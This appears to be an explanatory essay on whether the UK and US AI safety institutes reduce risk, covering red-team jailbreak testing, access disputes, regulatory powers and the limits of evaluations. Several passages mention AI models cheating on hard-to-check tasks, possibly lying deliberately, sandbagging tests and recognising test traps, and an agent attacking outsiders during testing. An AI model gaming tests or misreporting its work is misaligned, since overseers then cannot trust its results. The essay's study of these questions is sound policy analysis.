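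The institute did give some grounds for this reading. It warned that cheating could mislead users when a task is hard to check, and in some runs a model had considered whether an action would be cheating before taking it. But a model can mislead someone by handing in a bad result without intending to deceive them. The difference matters because clearer instructions might fix a misunderstanding but would do little about a model that deliberately lies.

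Constantin also called the institute Britain's "AI safety watchdog". The institute cannot punish a company or keep a cheating model off the market, though readers might assume that a watchdog can.

### How alarm and testing depend on each other

Public alarm helped to create the institutes. *Big bang, low bar* describes how extinction was already being discussed in the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament before the Bletchley summit, where the UK launched its institute. Alarm about extinction was probably not the only cause. In April 2023, a month before the heads of AI companies signed their statement on extinction, the UK had announced the taskforce that became the institute.

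The institutes' findings then feed back into the public debate. The day before the Zero Energy results came out, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said the world had reached a "tipping point" with AI and promised to put it at the top of the agenda when the UK leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Reports of the results included his remark, so readers saw the political warning and the technical finding together.

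Some people take part in both the technical work and the public debate, and some of the most alarmed have spent years doing the technical work. Hubinger runs technical research and published the most quoted extinction estimate of the autumn. Collin Burns went from Anthropic to head the American centre, though only for four days. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute moved from mathematics to campaigning.

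Critics of public alarm about AI worry that it harms the institutes' work. If the public expects every test to settle whether AI will kill everyone, a careful result about one network will seem either trivial or frightening. Attention from the top of government can also make results harder to publish, as happened when officials halted the American centre's public reports. And if the predicted disaster does not come, people may stop listening to more modest warnings.

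The opposite view is that without public alarm, the institutes would have little money or authority. Voluntary testing depends on companies wanting to look responsible, and looking responsible matters more when voters are paying attention. In Quinnipiac University's poll, 86% of Americans supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. In October 2026, a month after Coxon's resignation, the British government announced another £120 million for its institute, and Anthropic gave METR's staff access to its internal systems.

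The timing supports this view but does not prove it. Hacking incidents in July had already increased the pressure for outside scrutiny, and they were much more concrete than an extinction estimate. The institutes probably need public concern, but it does not have to be about extinction.

Public concern does not automatically give an institute more power. In autumn 2026 the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed voluntary safety standards at the White House. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports that they promised four layers of controls and audits, including internal evaluations, audits by an outside firm and reviews by each company's board. Trump called the standards "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves. The commitments CBS News lists do not include testing by the government's own centre.

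## Judging whether the work reduces risk

An institute can test dozens of models without making anyone safer. To judge an institute's work, it helps to separate four levels: what it does, what it finds, which decisions change as a result, and how much harm those decisions prevent. There is plenty of evidence about what institutes do but almost none about how much harm they prevent, even though governments set them up to prevent harm.

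### From tests run to harm avoided

Raconteur reports that AISI's evaluations covered 22 models and 1.8 million attempts to break safeguards or carry out illicit tasks. Such totals are easy to collect but mean little by themselves, because software can make most of the attempts. When The New York Times visited the institute, the red team used an algorithm to send a chatbot thousands of questions until it gave a recipe for anthrax. A faster algorithm would increase the number of attempts without producing any new findings.

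Findings are more informative. The 1.8 million attempts produced more than 62,000 harmful behaviours, a rate of about 3.4%, and every model was vulnerable. But many of the 62,000 may repeat the same weakness, and a rising total could mean that the testers improved or that the models got worse. It matters more whether the institute found something that the company and its other testers had missed.

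Readers can trace a changed decision, such as a fix, a delay or new official advice, if somebody recorded it. But most decisions have several causes, so readers also have to ask what would probably have happened without the institute.

Avoided harm is nearly impossible to observe because an attack that never happened leaves no record. Overall attack figures don't help much either. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause 'significant harm' without new rules* reports that the prime minister told MPs the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. This increase doesn't show that the institute failed, because attackers had better models than in the spring, victims may have become more willing to report attacks, and there might have been even more attacks without the institute.

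Estimating how much harm the institute prevents would require numbers that nobody knows for a real jailbreak. Suppose the institute finds a jailbreak that criminals would otherwise have had a 10% chance of using before the company fixed it, and that its use would have caused £5 million in damage. The expected harm is £500,000. If there was an 80% chance that another red team would have found the jailbreak in time, the institute's own contribution falls to £100,000. Companies could better estimate the chance of criminal use by searching their records for earlier uses of the same technique.

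### Fixes to safeguards

Safety institutes have the most direct influence when they privately report a weakness to the company that can fix it. Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, told The New York Times that companies "try to fix it, report something back to us". OpenAI did so after AISI broke GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards. Transformer reports that the companies' safety reports for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several weaknesses that AISI found.

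Without the institute, other red teams would probably have found some of these weaknesses. But few of those teams can draw on government knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks, so at least a few weaknesses would likely have remained at release. This is the best evidence that an institute's findings lead to changes, although much of it comes from the companies, which decide whom to credit.

When the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology announced the 40-fold rise in the time needed to break one kind of safeguard, it mentioned the institute's work with companies. But the companies had their own reasons to improve their safeguards, including their reputations and pressure from customers, so the institute doesn't deserve all the credit.

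Transformer found no weaknesses credited to the American centre in the same safety reports, so the centre's record is thinner than the UK institute's. But OpenAI publicly credited it with finding two weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent in 2025, and it may have reported others privately.

### Warnings to businesses and ministers

In April 2026 the UK institute was the only government body outside the United States with access to Claude Mythos Preview. It published its test findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. Two ministers then cited the test in an open letter to business leaders, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026). The ministers asked companies to discuss cyber risk at board level, get a basic security certificate called Cyber Essentials and sign up for the NCSC's free warnings of possible attacks.

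The ministers would probably have written something similar anyway, because Anthropic had held the model back over fears about hacking, and OpenAI had just expanded its programme for vetted cyber users. But they would have had to rely on companies' descriptions of their own products, which a sceptical board could dismiss as marketing. Kendall and Jarvis acknowledged that the steps they recommended were the same as for ordinary cyber threats. The letter could reduce harm only if it led more companies to take those steps. Comparing sign-ups for the NCSC's warnings before and after the letter would be one way to find out whether it did.

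The ministers also stated the finding less precisely than the institute had, writing that "frontier model capabilities" were doubling every four months. The institute's published estimate from February was 4.7 months, and it applied only to hacking tasks. Doubling every four months means eightfold growth in a year, compared with about sixfold at 4.7 months. The ministers may have seen a newer estimate, but businesses could not tell whether they had.

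The Zero Energy result had a similar effect in December. The NCSC told organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, according to Help Net Security. Peter Haigh of the NCSC acknowledged that the practical advice was more urgent but not new, Infosecurity Magazine reports. The NCSC would have given the same advice without the test, and an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions in late November was another reason to act. The institute contributed a concrete demonstration and an estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind, which gave a rough date by which to be ready.

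There is no sign that the result delayed the model's release. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that AISI tested a pre-release version from 10 to 13 November and that OpenAI released the model in mid-November. Businesses learned of the result on 1 December, about two weeks after customers got the model. OpenAI replied that the public version had stricter safeguards and that users needed extra vetting for wider access, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. OpenAI had already placed the model in the critical category for cybersecurity under its own safety framework, so it would probably have taken those measures anyway.

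The institute's influence on the prime minister is easier to document. In late November it sent Andy Burnham a letter warning that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though it called this highly uncertain. Burnham read passages from the letter to MPs on 30 November. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 10 Downing Street announced a Cabinet committee on AI, chaired by Burnham, and said the institute would publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

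Burnham had also spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind that weekend, and public alarm had been growing since September, so he might well have made AI a priority even without an institute. But he probably would not have had a technical assessment from his own officials to read out, or a team ready to draft the standards.

### The June 2026 withdrawal

AI safety institutes played little part in the most drastic government decision of the year. On 12 June the US Commerce Department imposed export controls that led Anthropic to turn off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. The government acted after discovering a jailbreak, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a summary of Financial Times reporting. In a House of Lords debate on 16 June, recorded in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), one member said that President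 Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to act.

The US centre belongs to the department that issued the order, and it seems to have tested the model days earlier. Its head, Chris Fall, had reportedly either briefed officials on what the model could do or been briefed on it himself. But Transformer attributes the decision to a struggle among people close to the president, including the former AI adviser David Sacks, the chief of staff Susie Wiles and the Treasury secretary Scott Bessent. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic the following Monday, but it was Bessent and Wiles who pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

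If this account is right, the withdrawal would probably have happened without the centre, and perhaps on the same day. Transformer relies partly on unnamed sources and argues for a stronger centre, but its account is consistent with how officials had sidelined the centre that spring.

A minister told the Lords that the UK institute had also tested both models before release and used its access to identify risks. This testing did not prevent the withdrawal or visibly affect it. The European Commission objected that security was a shared problem and that the measures should not discriminate against partners.

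The episode shows that a government can stop a model within hours even if its testers have no such power. It does not show that stopping these models reduced risk, because the shutdown also took them from people using them for defence. An influential institute could have helped by explaining what the jailbreak made possible, how much skill it took and what fix would be enough to restore access. Without that explanation, outsiders could not judge whether 18 days was too long or too short.

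### The lack of power and guaranteed access

Many critics think an institute that cannot stop a release is too weak. In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights reported in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* that no UK regulator could test an AI system before release or block one that posed unacceptable risks. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that companies set different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they meet them.

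That committee wants a new regulator, separate from the institute, with powers to pause dangerous training, delay a release or suspend a service. According to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, ministers would decide which risks are acceptable, the institute would supply the evidence and the regulator would enforce the limits. The separation would only partly address the worry that companies will stop cooperating with testers who can punish them, since a company would know that the institute's findings could reach the regulator.

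The government's position has shifted. In January 2025 it promised to put the institute on a statutory footing to strengthen its voluntary work with developers (Society for Computers & Law, *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, 2025). Six months later, when an MP asked whether it would give the institute statutory powers, the minister replied that regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025).

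Regulating at the point of use makes sense for a system like a medical chatbot, whose danger depends on how a hospital uses it. But it does not help when an agent attacks outsiders during a test, before the model has any users. After the Hugging Face incident, the chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked the AI minister whether voluntary commitments were still enough (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

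The same committee had already criticised the institute's dependence on companies for access in 2024. It was concerned by suggestions that some developers had not let the institute test their models before release, and it asked the next government to name any that refused (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*).

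The problem returned on 1 September 2026, when Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving the UK institute the early access that American organisations got. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out. The Cabinet Office replied that the institute was still working with Anthropic and had done pre-release testing of GPT-6 Astra only the week before. By 25 September, Kelly (2026) was reporting in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the institute would not get to test new models from OpenAI or Anthropic.

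Some British officials suspected that the US government had asked Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1, but they had no confirmation. Testing resumed by mid-October, but the interruption showed that the institute depends on the US government as well as on the companies. In July, the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee had warned in *Government must set out strategy to achieve sovereign AI capabilities* that the UK could lose access to technology at its partners' whim. A British law would solve only part of this problem. Parliament could require tests before a company sells a model in the UK, but it could not overrule an American ban on sharing the model, and the company might choose not to sell it there.

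### Secrecy and present harms

The New York Times reports that the institute shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies. Withholding some of it is justified, because a published jailbreak or weapons test would help attackers. But the institute could publish how many serious weaknesses it reported in a year, how many the companies fixed and how long the fixes took, without describing the weaknesses. Those figures would be the best available evidence of the institute's effect on decisions.

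Scrutiny by Parliament matters more when the institute keeps information from the public, but this scrutiny has not always gone smoothly. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained to the institute's director that the committee had asked for a meeting in July and waited almost two months for an answer. The institute then offered a date during a parliamentary recess. MPs can hear sensitive evidence in private, so secrecy does not explain the delay.

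Others object that the institute neglects harm AI is already doing. In February 2024 a House of Lords committee said that the government's view of AI safety had become too narrow and that exaggerated fears about human extinction must not distract from immediate problems (Society for Computers & Law's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024)). The immediate security risks it listed included cyberattacks and child abuse material. The institute now works on both, and the announcement that created its criminal misuse team also dropped bias from its focus (DSIT's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*).

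The reply is weaker for discrimination and privacy. A small technical body cannot study everything, and it can reasonably leave unfair decisions about loans or benefits to regulators. However, the Joint Committee on Human Rights found that existing law and regulation are poorly equipped to deal with such harms, which fall especially on minority communities. This is mainly a gap in the wider system, and it is a fair criticism of the institute only if ministers present its work as covering AI safety in general.

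### Why a failed attack does not prove safety

Even with unlimited access and legal powers, the institute could not be sure that its tests had found everything a model can do. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) explains that a test sets a lower bound on a model's ability. A model that completes a task can do at least that much, but one that fails may have failed because the testers didn't find the right tools or instructions.

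GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the flaws of a certain kind in a set of test programs. When other researchers gave it better tools, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. More runs with the original tools would not have revealed this. If a model fails ten runs out of ten, its true success rate could still be as high as about 31%, but that range accounts only for luck, not for the effect of different tools.

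The UK's AI Security Institute saw a later version of Claude Mythos Preview solve a range that the earlier version had never completed, and noted that capability can jump without the release of a new model. A test result can therefore go out of date even if the product's name hasn't changed.

For misuse, this limit is manageable in principle. Testers only need to be better than the attackers at drawing out a model's abilities, and they have an advantage if they can use a version without safeguards. They lose this advantage if someone steals the weights or the company publishes them. They may also be less skilled than a hostile state's specialists, and they can miss kinds of attack nobody has thought of.

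The limit is more serious for a model that acts against people's wishes, because it might deliberately underperform on tests or later use abilities that no tester drew out. Retraining can sometimes reveal what a model can do, but only if people have examples of the skill to train it on. Barnett and Thiergart add that a test that tempts a model to misbehave can catch bad behaviour but can never prove that the model is safe.

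They are also sceptical of using tests as an early warning. Many company safety policies assume that a model will show weaker warning signs before it becomes dangerous, and Zero Energy illustrates the risk of relying on this. GPT-5.6 Sol, from July, never solved it, but GPT-6 Astra, from September, reliably did, so only about two months separated consistent failure from reliable success.

Barnett and Thiergart work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to AI development, but their argument about lower bounds does not depend on that position. Researchers have since mostly found ways around the problem. Larger token budgets raise the lower bound closer to a model's real ability, while safety cases and AI control do not have to rely on the model being incapable.

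Testers have also become better at measuring how models behave, for instance in the studies of cheating and sabotage. But these studies still rely on traps, which models increasingly recognise. In its November letter to Burnham, the institute conceded that there is "no reliable evidence" that today's safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

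This makes it risky to treat a passed test as reassurance. A company could advertise that a government institute had examined its model, and customers might take that as approval. Ministers can encourage the same mistake, as when Downing Street offered other countries the institute's expertise to help "ensure the safety" of frontier models, which no test can do. Common methods would make institutes' scores easier to compare, but a working jailbreak proves a weakness whatever method the testers used. This partly answers an objection reported by Raconteur, that institutes cannot declare a model safe or unsafe because their methods differ.

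Tests are still useful within these limits. Barnett and Thiergart think tests can give governments a shared set of facts for deciding when to require more protection. Negative results would mislead fewer people if institutes always published them with the time, access and computing budget the testers had.

### Signs of an effective institute

Parliamentary committees have done most of the public scrutiny of the UK institute, focusing on its powers and access. There seems to be no public audit of whether its work reduces risk, so readers have to rely on indirect evidence.

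ABC News compares AI safety with car safety. The American road safety agency crashes cars into walls, shares the data with the public and sets national standards. An AI institute that only ran tests, without sharing the results or setting standards, would do little to reduce risk, however good its engineers were. The table checks the two largest national bodies for five signs of whether their work reduces risk.

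| Sign | UK institute | US centre |
|---|---|---|
| It tests models early enough to change something | Often, but it missed Mythos 5.1 and ran Zero Energy on GPT-6.2 Astra only days before release | It has agreements for early tests, but the public rarely learns the dates |
| Outsiders can trace its findings to fixes | Yes, through several company safety reports | Yes in 2025, but Transformer found no credited weaknesses in the 2026 reports it checked |
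| It publishes unwelcome results | Yes, including its own July incident, though much stays private | It has published on Chinese models, but officials halted its public reports in June |
| Decision-makers use its evidence | Yes, ministers and the prime minister have cited it | Apparently very little in the June withdrawal |
| Someone must respond to a serious finding | No | No |

The most convincing sign would be a decision that cost somebody money, such as a company postponing a launch because of an institute's test. Neither body seems to have a well-documented public case of this. The UK institute does clearly better on the other signs. The US centre's weak results reflect how the administration has treated it more than the quality of its staff, whom Transformer ranks among the strongest technical people in Washington. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support,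 which suggests the company finds its work useful, although a developer might also prefer a voluntary tester to a regulator.
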